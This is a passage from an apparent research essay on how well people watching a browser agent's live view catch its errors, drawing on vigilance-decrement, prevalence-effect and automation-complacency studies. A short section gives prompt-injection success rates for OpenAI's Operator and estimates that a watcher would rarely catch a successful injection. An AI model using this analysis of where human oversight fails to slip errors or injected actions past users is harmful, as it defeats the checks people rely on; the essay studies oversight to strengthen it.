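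More participants would make the counts more reliable, but two numbers, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, still couldn't determine three unknowns: sensitivity, caution and lapses. McCarley and Yamani (2020), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, got around this by varying the strength of the signal. Their participants looked at pairs of dots for 20 minutes and judged whether the gap between the two dots was wider than a set limit. Some gaps were close to the limit and others were far from it.

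If you plot the share of "yes" answers against the width of the gap, you get an S-shaped psychometric curve, and each possible change affects a different part of it:

- **Caution** moves the curve sideways, because people want a wider gap before they say yes.
- **Poorer sensitivity** makes the curve less steep, because people confuse gaps on either side of the limit more often.
- **Lapses** lower the top of the curve. Anyone who is looking will report an enormous gap, so a person who misses one probably wasn't looking.

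The bottom of the curve shows how often people say yes to a gap that is obviously too small. These answers, which researchers call guessing, suggest people answered without looking.

One person sees too few signals in four minutes to produce a usable curve, so McCarley and Yamani used a statistical model that pooled data from 99 young adults. They compared the first four minutes with the last four and found all three changes: poorer discrimination, more caution and more lapses. The published version, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), concludes that people can lose sensitivity during a vigilance task, but that lapses also contribute to the decline.

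The finding that sensitivity declines has not held up well since. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2022) applied the same method to existing data from 553 people, who had to notice when an arrow was slightly above or below its usual position. An earlier analysis of these data, using A′, had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity, but the psychometric curves showed more caution and more lapses instead. Román-Caballero and colleagues suspected that McCarley and Yamani's participants had gradually forgotten the set limit, rather than become less able to see the gap.

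In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people judged pairs of dots in moving visual noise at 40 pairs a minute, a task designed to make a loss of sensitivity as likely as possible. The analysis gave decisive evidence that people became more cautious and lapsed more often, and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also traced an apparent loss of sensitivity in an earlier study to a misspecified statistical model. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decline to caution and lapses. McCarley and Yamani were both on the replication team, so it is not a fully independent check on their method.

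Skinner and Giesbrecht had recommended a different way to get better data, using a task in which images follow one another continuously and the signal is an image that stays on the screen a little longer than the others. Detection can drop within three minutes, so an experimenter can measure the decline several times in a session and use instructions or rewards to encourage more false alarms.

*Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this task that required people to answer "short" or "long" for every image. In an ordinary vigilance task, someone who doesn't respond may have seen nothing wrong or may not have been looking. Here, someone who gave no answer had probably lapsed, while someone who answered "short" had usually made a judgment. Over successive blocks of about five minutes, people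 called fewer of the long images long and made fewer false alarms, so the criterion rose, while d′ did not reliably change. People also left more images unanswered, but this did not account for the rise in the criterion. Some of the "short" answers could still have been automatic key presses by people thinking about something else.

### Reading numbers instead of judging gaps

In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a task that involves reading, so it is closer to watching a web page than tasks with dots, flashes or tones are. They asked people to imagine that they were monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared. The numbers averaged 490 in normal conditions and 510 during an attack, and one display in five showed an attack. Individual numbers varied a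 good deal, so participants had to estimate the average of all four.

The 180 people in the analysis did the task for 12 minutes. Between the first and last four minutes, the estimated lapse rate rose from 5 to 7 percent, and people became less likely to guess "attack" during a lapse. But their estimates of the average became slightly more accurate, perhaps through practice, and they did not grow more cautious. These changes were small and partly offset each other. The hit rate fell by about one percentage point, too little to be clear evidence of a decline.

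Gyles and colleagues suggest that caution held steady because the instructions gave people a number to remember. Normal readings were generally below 500 and attacks above it, so nobody had to work out a cutoff from experience or keep a mental image of one. Requests to a browser agent often include a similarly explicit detail, such as "Thursday", which is easier to remember than the usual brightness of a light.

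The result is less reassuring than it sounds because participants missed roughly a quarter of the attacks from the start, partly because the two sets of numbers overlapped too much for anyone to catch them all. Other tasks with digits have also produced large declines. In a 2019 experiment by Claypoole and others, cited by Gyles and colleagues, people compared pairs of single digits, and their hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. Signals made up at most 2 percent of events in that experiment, compared with 20 percent in the network task.

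Based on the recent experiments, growing caution and more frequent lapses are the best-supported causes of the decline. The case for a loss of sensitivity is weaker than it looked in 1995, but Klein and Feltmate think it would be a mistake to rule it out for every task. They want researchers to repeat the work of Parasuraman and See with methods that can separate a loss of sensitivity from caution and lapses.

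### Three ways to miss Wednesday

A user can let the agent book the wrong day because they are looking away, can't tell that the date is wrong, or suspect an error but are too cautious to step in. These failures happen at different steps between the error and its correction.

With poorer discrimination, the user looks at "Wednesday" and doesn't recognise it as wrong. If sensitivity does fall in front of a live view, a fading memory of the standard, which Román-Caballero and colleagues proposed for the dots, is a more plausible reason than noisy perception. After 15 minutes of watching the agent choose vegetables, the user may no longer be sure which evening they asked for. Gyles and colleagues point out that when categories are distinct and the display is clear, as with odd and even digits, people seldom misperceive one as the other and are more likely to guess or blunder. Wednesday and Thursday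 are just as distinct, so the same probably applies to them.

A user who has become more cautious about interrupting sees "Wednesday", feels that something is off and lets it pass. Early in the session, the same doubt might have made this user stop the agent and check, but after a long run of correct actions it no longer does. The user will also interrupt the agent less often when nothing is wrong, so this kind of miss is easy to mistake for growing confidence in a good product.

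During a lapse, the user doesn't take in the date at all, so their memory of the request and their willingness to interrupt make no difference. Larger type won't help unless it draws them back to the screen.

A company that recorded only whether the user pressed the stop button could not distinguish these cases. It would learn more by pausing the agent just after the error and asking the user what date the agent had chosen and whether it was right. A user whose attention had lapsed probably couldn't name the date. One who had failed to recognise the error would name Wednesday and call it correct, and one who had become too cautious would name Wednesday and say they had wondered about it.

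## How a browser stream differs from laboratory displays

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks in which people watch dots or clock hands or listen to tones, and few researchers have checked whether the decline also occurs in real jobs. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the Medline database but only four of real work: two of radar operators, one of baggage screeners and one of breast cancer screening. In the first radar study, operators searching for submarines got worse after 30 minutes and those searching for aircraft after 45. The second appears to be the NORAD study, which found no overall decline.

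Some differences between a live browser view and a laboratory display should make the decline in vigilance steeper, others should make it gentler, and a few mainly affect how well people watch from the start.

### How many events a minute

Vigilance researchers have a cut-off of 24 events a minute, or one every 2.5 seconds. Klein and Feltmate recount that Swets, summarizing an analysis by Parasuraman and Davies, wrote in 1977 that people lost sensitivity in tasks that presented events at or above this rate and also required comparison with a remembered standard.

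Task timings show where current agents stand. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, tested 56 combinations of model and settings on OSWorld, a set of everyday desktop tasks, and 21 on its longer successor, OSWorld 2.0. They counted each click, key combination, typed string or requested pause as one action. Many agents send several actions in one batch, which a watcher would see as a burst. Dividing the average number of actions by the average time gives these rates:

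| Agent, at low reasoning effort | Tasks | Time per task | Actions per minute | Bursts per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld | 90 seconds | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld | 86 seconds | 17 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OSWorld | 100 seconds | 27 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OSWorld | 74 seconds | 31 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0 | 15 minutes | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0 | 23 minutes | 14 | 6 |

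Only five of the 56 combinations exceeded 24 actions a minute on the shorter tasks, and none of the 21 combinations tested on the longer tasks did. Those five scored no higher than 76 percent, while the best combinations reached 92 percent. Someone watching one of the five would have more mistakes to catch and less time to judge each action.

These were desktop tasks, only some of them in a browser, but web agents seem to be no faster. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) puts the usual time for one reasoning step in a browser agent at 5 to 15 seconds, which allows 4 to 12 steps a minute. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026), a large open model needed 47 seconds per step when it read a page's full code (at most one step a minute) and about 12 seconds when it read a shortened version (at most five).

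Small models could change this. In *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), two of them took between 0.24 and 0.41 seconds per step. But in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the screen took 2.14 seconds on average to settle after an agent's action. A small model that waited for the screen to settle each time would take about 24 steps a minute, almost exactly the cut-off.

The actions also come in bursts, which the averages don't show. At low effort on OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra typically sent just over three actions in a batch. The computer carried them out and returned a new screenshot in a little over two seconds, a rate of roughly 80 actions a minute. A watcher would then see a still picture for about 13 seconds while the model prepared the next batch.

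The watcher also cannot easily predict the next burst. Aggarwal and colleagues ran this model five times on a spreadsheet task of cleaning up movie titles, and it took two to seven batches. The two-batch run lasted 40 seconds and the seven-batch run lasted 97. Irregular timing lowered detection in the laboratory, and bursts from an agent may have the same effect.

An agent's action is also harder to judge than a flash of light. A click can bring up a page with dozens of prices, so ten actions a minute on a shopping site may demand more of the watcher than 24 flashes a minute. The cut-off is based on much simpler events, so a rate below it is weak evidence that the pace is comfortable.

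Detection might decline even at a comfortable pace. In *Decision and Stress* (1971), Broadbent concluded that when brief signals come at a slow pace, people keep their sensitivity but grow more cautious about reporting them. The event rate of most current agents is therefore little reason to expect users to lose sensitivity, but they may still become more reluctant to press stop.

### Checking the screen against memory

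A user watching the live view usually compares each page with their request from memory. Some products show the conversation in a panel beside the page, but the user still has to look away from the page to reread the request. This resembles a successive task in Parasuraman's taxonomy, and the demand on memory should make the vigilance decrement steeper.

The 1995 meta-analysis by See, Howe, Warm and Dember gives some support for this. The average effect size for the loss of sensitivity was 0.76 in five fast conditions where people compared letters, digits or other symbols with a remembered standard. It was 0.47 in 30 fast conditions where they could see everything they needed for the comparison.

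The same data give reason to doubt that the 2.5-second cut-off matters much here. In three slow conditions with remembered symbols, the effect size was 0.78, about the same as in the fast ones. Klein and Feltmate add that the meta-analysis's statistical model predicted slightly smaller losses at faster rates for this kind of task. Eight conditions are too few to be sure, and some of the apparent losses may have been growing caution. But there is no evidence here that vigilance declines less in a user who is checking from memory when the agent is slow.

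Users watching a browser agent also have to remember more than participants in most laboratory tasks. A participant might have to keep one brightness or one number in mind. A grocery order can include 20 products, a delivery evening and an instruction not to accept substitutes, and the user has to recall each detail when it becomes relevant.

In advice on reviewing security footage, Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) warn that people are poor at detecting differences and often overestimate their ability to do so. People watching an agent's browser may make the same mistake when comparing the page with their request. A user who feels sure of noticing a wrong date has little reason to scroll back and check the request.

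### Errors that stay, flash past or never appear

Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection did not decline when signals stayed on the display, which is more encouraging for someone watching a browser. Kamrud and colleagues likewise list shorter signals among the features that make the decline larger.

Lapses in attention may explain why. Suppose a user's attention drifts for ten seconds out of every 40. An error visible for one second, at a random moment, will fall entirely within a lapse about 23 percent of the time, but an error visible for 20 seconds never will. If the lapses later grow to 20 seconds out of every 40, the user will miss about 48 percent of the one-second errors but still see at least part of every 20-second one.

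Whether this protection applies depends on the error. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 221 Reddit posts and interviews with 14 users to study what goes wrong when people use such agents. Examples include wrong items, wrong quantities and misdirected messages. The paper groups failures by the stage of the agent's work, such as understanding the request or acting on the page, but how long each error stays visible matters more to a watcher.

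A wrong item in the shopping cart is a lasting signal because it stays in the list, with its picture and price, and appears again at checkout. A wrong delivery evening also stays visible as long as the order summary is on screen. If the agent pauses for 13 seconds between bursts, whatever is on the page at the end of a burst will stay there longer than most brief glances away.

By Broadbent's rule, watchers should get little or no worse at detecting these errors over time. The rule covers only change over time, so a user could still look at "Wednesday" for the full 13 seconds without recognising it as wrong. It also assumes that the watcher will look again, but someone who has already accepted the cart as correct may not reread it.

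Other errors are visible only briefly. Suppose the supermarket's site has a box that permits substitutes, and the agent ticks it and clicks "Continue" in the same batch of actions. The tick might be visible for a second or less, and the next page may not show it. When an agent addresses a message to the wrong person, the name is visible only until the agent sends the message. These errors resemble the brief signals in laboratory tasks, so detection should decline over time as it does there. Such errors may become more common as agents combine more actions in one step.

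The site can also show a message that the agent misses between screenshots, such as a brief notice that Thursday is no longer available. Su and colleagues report that on OSWorld tasks, an average of 6.5 seconds passes between the screenshot and the action based on it. In their own runs with one large model, the screen changed during this gap in about 17 percent of steps, but the part the agent was aiming at changed for only about 1 percent of aimed actions. A live view shows these changes as they happen, so an attentive user may be the only one to see the notice.

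Some errors never appear on the screen, because every page the agent opens is accurate and the mistake is failing to open another. For example, the agent might choose a Wednesday delivery because the first page of times has no Thursday slots, without checking the second page. It might also report the cheapest flight it found after leaving an airline out of its search.

To catch an omission, such as a flight the agent overlooked, the user has to know what should have appeared and notice that it didn't. Time on watch may matter little, because most users would miss the omission even in the first minute. A user who suspects an omission may have to repeat the search, which defeats the purpose of using an agent.

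### Errors that depend on what the user wanted

Participants in a laboratory know exactly what the signal is. Mackworth's watchers looked for a double jump of a clock hand, which was always a signal. People watching an agent's browser have no such fixed signal, because the same delivery slot is right for one user and wrong for another.

Fisk and Schneider's participants avoided the vigilance decrement only on targets they had practised until detection became automatic. Even daily use may not give browser users this protection, because their targets change with every request. For example, Wednesday may be the wrong day for one order and the right day for the next.

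Sometimes the user has no clear target even for a single task. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) had 20 people shop or book a vacation rental through an agent that a researcher was secretly operating. The researchers made some tasks ambiguous and put errors in others. With an ambiguous request, users may work out what they wanted only after seeing what the agent picked. Until then, they can't tell whether a choice is a signal or a harmless event, which makes it harder to decide when to interrupt.

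Without a defined target, people also tend to see what they are prepared to see. Nasholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate stealth or inattentional blindness?*, describe inattentional blindness, the failure to detect something unexpected but clearly visible while attending to a scene. They cite research by Most, Scholl, Clifford and Simons, who found that whether people noticed an unexpected object depended most on what kind of information they were ready for. A user checking that the agent picks the right vegetables may not see it tick the box for substitutes, even while looking at the page.

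The cursor shows where the agent is acting, so the user is less uncertain about where to look than someone monitoring several dials. But it can also draw the eye away from a warning elsewhere on the page. Overall, the lack of a fixed target should mainly lower the starting level of detection. Its effect on the decline in detection over time is harder to predict.

### What security-camera operators miss

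Monitoring security cameras is closer to watching a browser than the clock test is, because camera operators also watch unscripted video for loosely defined events. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015) tested 42 full-time operators and 31 novices on a 90-minute video with four types of target behavior. The operators are apparently the ones whose swings in concentration See describes. Across both groups, people detected half of the target behaviors and raised many false alarms.

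All of the target behaviors were visible on the video, according to Donald's (2011) doctoral thesis, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, which appears to describe the same research. The frequent false alarms also suggest that extreme caution was not the main problem.

How detection changed over time depended on the watcher's background. The 42 operators showed no decline as a group, but detection fell during the session among the 13 generalists, who did surveillance in control rooms, as it did among the novices. Detection among the 29 specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved.

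If everyone saw the same events in the same order, harder events late in the video could explain why one group declined but not why another improved at the same time. It is less certain that experience caused the difference, because the researchers could not assign people to be specialists, and specialists may have differed from the others in training, selection or motivation. There were also only thirteen generalists. Within the groups, people's detection fell and rose sharply at different times, much as their concentration did.

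Donald also tried to keep people alert by inserting images into the video. One group saw generic images, another saw images related to the target behaviors, and a third saw none. There were signs that the images helped people stay alert, but any improvement in detecting the behaviors was not statistically significant.

These results suggest that varied content isn't enough to hold attention. Footage of people at work is far more varied than a clock hand, yet the performance of novices and generalists still declined. Browser users may be more engaged because the groceries and the money are their own, but they can be interested in the page without checking the agent. For example, someone who starts reading a recipe beside the vegetables may miss the delivery date.

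Varied displays also take more work to monitor. In *Searching for threat*, Howard, Troscianko and colleagues report that camera monitoring has a high workload, and that performance drops quickly as the workload rises. Laboratory experiments suggest that performance depends heavily on how complex the scenes are and how many screens people watch. A user watching one agent on one page has an easier task than a camera operator with a wall of monitors, but running three agents at once removes some of that advantage.

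The 50 percent figure therefore does not predict how well browser users would perform. Like the novices, they have seldom practised monitoring, but they know better than a camera operator what the right outcome is. The 90-minute session is also a poor guide to how detection changes during a ten-minute order. The low overall detection rate is more relevant to short tasks, because participants knew which four behaviors to look for and had them in plain view, yet still missed half of the occurrences.

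## Why rare errors are missed from the first minute

When signals are a low proportion of events (low prevalence), people miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it doesn't need time on watch to develop, so it can affect even a two-minute browser task.

### Searching for things that are seldom there

In the best-known demonstration, an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

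*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have since found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for road hazards. The largest body of data comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about screening luggage. Over about 200 million trials, players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

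Adding watchers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labeling data for AI systems missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one version of the task, people missed more than half of the targets when 10 percent of items were targets, and pooling several people's answers did not reduce the misses. A majority vote can't catch a target that most people overlook.

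The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed rare lesions more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy and people made few errors of any kind.

In most of these tasks, the image stays on the screen until the person moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with older vigilance experiments, where the signal soon vanished. The vigilance decrement may therefore have little effect on whether a person notices a wrong date that stays in the grocery order summary, but the prevalence effect can still make them miss it.

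### More caution, or less attention

Vigilance researchers had noticed the effect decades before Wolfe's team. In *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) gave five groups the same 40-minute task but varied the share of signals from 2 to 36 percent. A row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and a signal was a row in which one disk was slightly larger than the rest. The groups with more signals detected a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. The groups differed in how readily they reported a signal (their criterion), but had about the same sensitivity (d′).

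The two problems can also make each other worse. Klein and Feltmate report that people in this experiment grew somewhat more cautious as the watch went on, and more so when signals were rare.

Later studies of visual search mostly agree that low prevalence makes people more cautious. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading account in which people need more evidence before they call something a target, and give up searching sooner, when targets are rare. Studies disagree somewhat about sensitivity (d′), since *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* reports that the share of targets affected it too.

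Some misses may occur because people who have pressed the "absent" key many times in a row press it again out of habit, then realize their mistake a moment later. This explanation hardly applies to a live view, where the user presses nothing while the agent seems to be doing well.

Lapses of attention may explain much more of why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T was present in 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and adding prevalence to statistical models that already included mind wandering usually did little to improve them.

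Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering is the whole explanation, because the competing models were often close and two decades of other research point to some direct effect. Their session was also long, so time on task may have caused some of the mind wandering, which makes the result a weaker guide to the opening minutes of a watch.

Feedback also matters. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more cautious about reporting rare targets only when they learned after each answer whether it was right. In some tasks without feedback, people who judged ambiguous items one at a time instead began to count more of them as targets. But Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still found more misses when targets were rare.

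A user who stops a browser agent over a correct delivery date finds out immediately that there was no need, but one who overlooks a wrong date may not find out until the groceries arrive. Users never discover some errors at all. Most of their feedback is therefore that the agent was right, which should make them more reluctant to stop it.

This learning can carry over from one session to the next. In a large online experiment on skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, people who had just finished a block with few dangerous lesions and regular feedback were less willing to call a lesion dangerous in the next block. By the same process, a user whose last fifty grocery orders went well could be reluctant to interrupt the next one from the start. A new user, without that history, may be more suspicious at first.

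### Moving displays and rare attacks

Most prevalence experiments show people separate still images and have them answer "present" or "absent" for each. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, used a task closer to a live view. Students watched 35 disks that kept changing color and pressed a key whenever one turned green. Each target stayed green for about two seconds. Disks turned green 60 times in one 15-minute session and ten times in another. The students missed a larger share of the targets in the session with ten, and took longer to report the ones they caught.

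In another experiment, Chan and Chan also asked people to detect flashes, as a separate measure of vigilance. People detected the flashes about equally well whether the color targets were common or rare, so a general drop in alertness doesn't easily explain the extra misses. Paavola and Moore also found this prevalence effect in a continuously changing display (*The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task*, 2025).

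Two computer-security experiments tested the effect on text. In *Cyber Vigilance* (2016), Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues had 24 people act as network defenders for 40 minutes. New internet addresses appeared at the top of the screen, and the signal was an address and port number that exactly matched an entry lower in the same column. The display changed 8 or 16 times a minute, similar to the pace of several current agents, and 5 or 20 percent of the changes contained a signal.

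At the faster pace, people detected about 77 percent of signals in the first ten minutes when signal prevalence was 20 percent, and about 60 percent when it was 5 percent. The 5 percent group fell to 44 percent in the last ten minutes. The initial gap between the groups was about as large as this later drop. At the slower pace, people detected 96 percent of signals in the first ten minutes at 20 percent prevalence and 88 percent at 5 percent prevalence. Each group had only six people, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

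Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, studied rare attacks in email. Participants handled 300 messages, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. The evidence at that rate is limited because each person saw only three attacks and there were only 33 participants, all students, according to *Phishing psychology* (2019) by the security company Kaspersky.

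Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox". When software blocks most attacks, the person using it becomes more likely to miss the ones that get through. Similarly, a company that makes its browser agent more accurate could make users more likely to miss the agent's remaining errors.

### How rare an agent's errors are

In January 2025, OpenAI reported the results of an early test of Operator, run without safeguards on 100 typical requests. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person.

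A sample of 100 leaves considerable uncertainty, and OpenAI has since retired the model that made these mistakes. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90 percent. Operator asked for confirmation in a similar share of the cases where it should have, 92 percent, so OpenAI may have assumed that users notice the mistake once they are asked.

Benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much agents have improved. On the OSWorld desktop tasks, Operator's model succeeded 38 percent of the time in March 2025, while the best combinations that Aggarwal and colleagues tested in 2026 reached 92 percent. If everyday mistakes fell in proportion to benchmark failures, which dropped from 62 to 8 percent, 13 errors per 100 tasks would become fewer than two. But a benchmark failure can be harmless, such as when an agent gives up, and agents can also make mistakes during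 tasks they pass.

Prompt-injection figures are rates per attack, and most tasks presumably involve no attack. On 31 attack scenarios that had worked on earlier versions, Operator's January 2025 model was susceptible 23 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent without safeguards. The figure fell to 20 percent when OpenAI replaced the model in May (OpenAI, 2025). If one task in 1,000 met an attack and a fifth of those attacks worked, the user would encounter one successful attack in 5,000 tasks.

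Comparing agent errors with laboratory signals requires counting actions as well as tasks. If we assume 30 actions per task, Operator's 13 errors fall among 3,000 actions, which is about one in 230, or 0.43 percent. This prevalence is well below the lowest rate in any of the monitoring experiments above. At 13 actions a minute, a user would see one error about every 18 minutes of watching.

### What an ideal watcher would do

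Missing rare errors can be rational. Suppose a watcher has the same sensitivity as the user in the earlier example (a d′ of 2.9), knows exactly how rare errors are, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, with a miss and a false alarm each counting as one mistake. The calculation assumes that the bell curves have equal width, as in the earlier formulas, and that the watcher judges each action separately.

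Before looking at an action, the watcher knows the odds are about 230 to 1 that it is correct. Stopping the agent makes sense only if what they see is at least 230 times as likely to come from an error as from a correct action. A typical error, one that gives the average evidence for a signal, produces evidence that is only about 67 times as likely to come from an error (e raised to the power of d′²/2). The watcher would be quite suspicious, but the odds would still be more than 3 to 1 that the action was correct, so they should let it pass.

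The general rule uses β, the ratio of likelihoods that the evidence must reach:

β = (harmless events ÷ signals) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

c = ln β ÷ d′

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ, the inverse of z, gives the share of the area under the bell curve that lies below a given point. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 230 and its logarithm is 5.44. Dividing by 2.9 gives a criterion of 1.87. The hit rate is then Φ(1.45 − 1.87), or Φ(−0.42), which is 34 percent. False alarms occur on about one in 2,300 correct actions.

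This ideal watcher misses two thirds of the errors while paying full attention. Over 100 tasks, the watcher would miss about nine errors and raise about one false alarm. The user in the earlier example, who caught 80 percent of errors and stopped 2 percent of correct actions, would miss about three errors but interrupt the agent needlessly about 60 times.

Paying for the wrong groceries is usually worse than pausing to check a date. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β falls to 2.3, the criterion falls to 0.29 and the hit rate rises to 88 percent. The user would then raise a false alarm on about 4 percent of correct actions, or a little over one per task, and might not put up with that.

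People may not adjust this much to the consequences of errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards for finding rare targets reduced the prevalence effect, but prevalence had the stronger influence when the two conflicted. The 88 percent is therefore what someone could achieve by weighing those consequences perfectly, and users may do worse.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one of them and keeps the rest.

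| Assumption | Prevalence | Hits, equal costs | Hits, a miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 actions per task, d′ of 2.9 | 1 in 231 | 34% | 88% |
| 10 actions per task | 1 in 77 | 48% | 94% |
| 150 actions per task | 1 in 1,154 | 16% | 73% |
| d′ of 1.62 | 1 in 231 | 0.5% | 62% |
| One judgment per task | 13 in 100 | 79% | 99% |

Thirty actions is plausible for a short task. The times and rates that Aggarwal and colleagues measured imply about 20 to 45 actions for an OSWorld task, and 150 or more for the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. But in a survey of 86 deployed systems cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

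A d′ of 2.9 may be too high. In *The Geometry of Suspicion*, people who judged whether emails were phishing averaged 1.62. At that level, an ideal watcher who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would almost never stop the agent, because the evidence would hardly ever be strong enough to outweigh the rarity of errors. But noticing "Wednesday" in place of "Thursday" is probably easier than spotting a convincing phishing email, at least for a user who remembers the request.

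The most encouraging case is the last row of the table, where the user judges the whole order at checkout. Errors occur in 13 out of 100 orders, so much weaker evidence is enough to justify stopping. This assumes that people can judge a whole order as accurately as a single action, which is doubtful for a basket of 20 products, and that the error is still visible at checkout. Even so, part of the difficulty seems to come from judging every click separately.

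A watcher is much more likely to miss a successful prompt injection. At a rate of one in 5,000 tasks, it occurs once in 150,000 actions. Even if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an ideal watcher with a d′ of 2.9 would report only about 14 percent of these injections. A miss would have to be far worse than that to justify constant suspicion, as it might be if someone's bank account were at stake.

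### Whether a better agent leaves more errors unnoticed

Suppose the agent becomes ten times more reliable, so that 1,000 tasks contain 13 errors instead of 130. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal watcher's hit rate falls from 88 to 64 percent, but the number of undetected errors still drops from about 16 to 5. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the hit rate falls from 34 to 11 percent, and undetected errors drop from about 86 to 12.

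When an agent's errors fall by some factor, fewer go undetected as long as the share people miss rises by a smaller factor. For the ideal watcher with the higher penalty for a miss, this holds whenever fewer than about one action in ten is wrong, and an agent with a higher error rate would hardly be usable.

Most of the experimental results show people missing a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In 1,000 images, people would miss about 35 of 500 targets at Wolfe's 50 percent prevalence and 3 of 10 at 1 percent. In the first ten minutes of the faster network task, the average person missed about seven of 32 signals at 20 percent prevalence and three of eight at 5 percent.

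Results from the game Airport Scanner suggest that players can miss a rarer item more times in total, even though it appears less often. If an item appeared in 100 of 10,000 bags and players caught 92 percent, they would miss eight. If another appeared in 15 bags and they caught 27 percent, they would miss 11. This comparison is rough because the published rates are averages for groups of items, and the rare items may have been harder to see. Still, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* calls detection at these rates "disturbingly poor".

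Players of the game also had to look for many kinds of item at once, as someone watching an agent does. Chan and Chan found that when people looked for two colors in the same display, they missed the rarer one more often. In Operator's test, one of the 13 errors was an email to the wrong person, a rate of one in 3,000 actions. A user who has learned to check for wrong products and quantities may be badly prepared to catch a misaddressed email, even if the agent makes plenty of other errors.

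These comparisons assume that the user keeps watching, which may no longer be worthwhile. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking someone else's work in full is worthwhile only when the chance of an error multiplied by its cost exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose watching an order takes ten minutes and catches every error. At 13 errors per 100 orders, watching is worthwhile if the average error would take more than 77 minutes to fix. With an agent ten times more reliable, the average error would have to take nearly 13 hours to fix.

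A user who follows this rule will often stop watching as the agent improves, and will then miss every remaining error. With the agent that is ten times better, the user would miss 13 errors in 1,000 tasks, slightly fewer than the 16 that the ideal watcher would miss with the old agent. If the agent were only five times better, the user would miss 26, and would have been safer watching the old one.

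## What happens when people monitor automation that seldom fails

Someone who watches a browser agent is the backup for a machine that usually succeeds without help. Participants in the clock test weren't backing up a machine, and if they missed a double jump, nothing else would have detected it. People may watch less closely when a machine is already doing the work, and researchers have tested this mostly in simulated cockpits, control rooms and cars.

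The usual name for the problem is automation complacency, or checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well for some time. The word "complacency" was in use in aviation by 1976. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes a NASA manual for classifying incident reports, which defines complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance" and attributes it to an unjustified assumption that the system is working properly.

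### Gauges that software watches too

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems.

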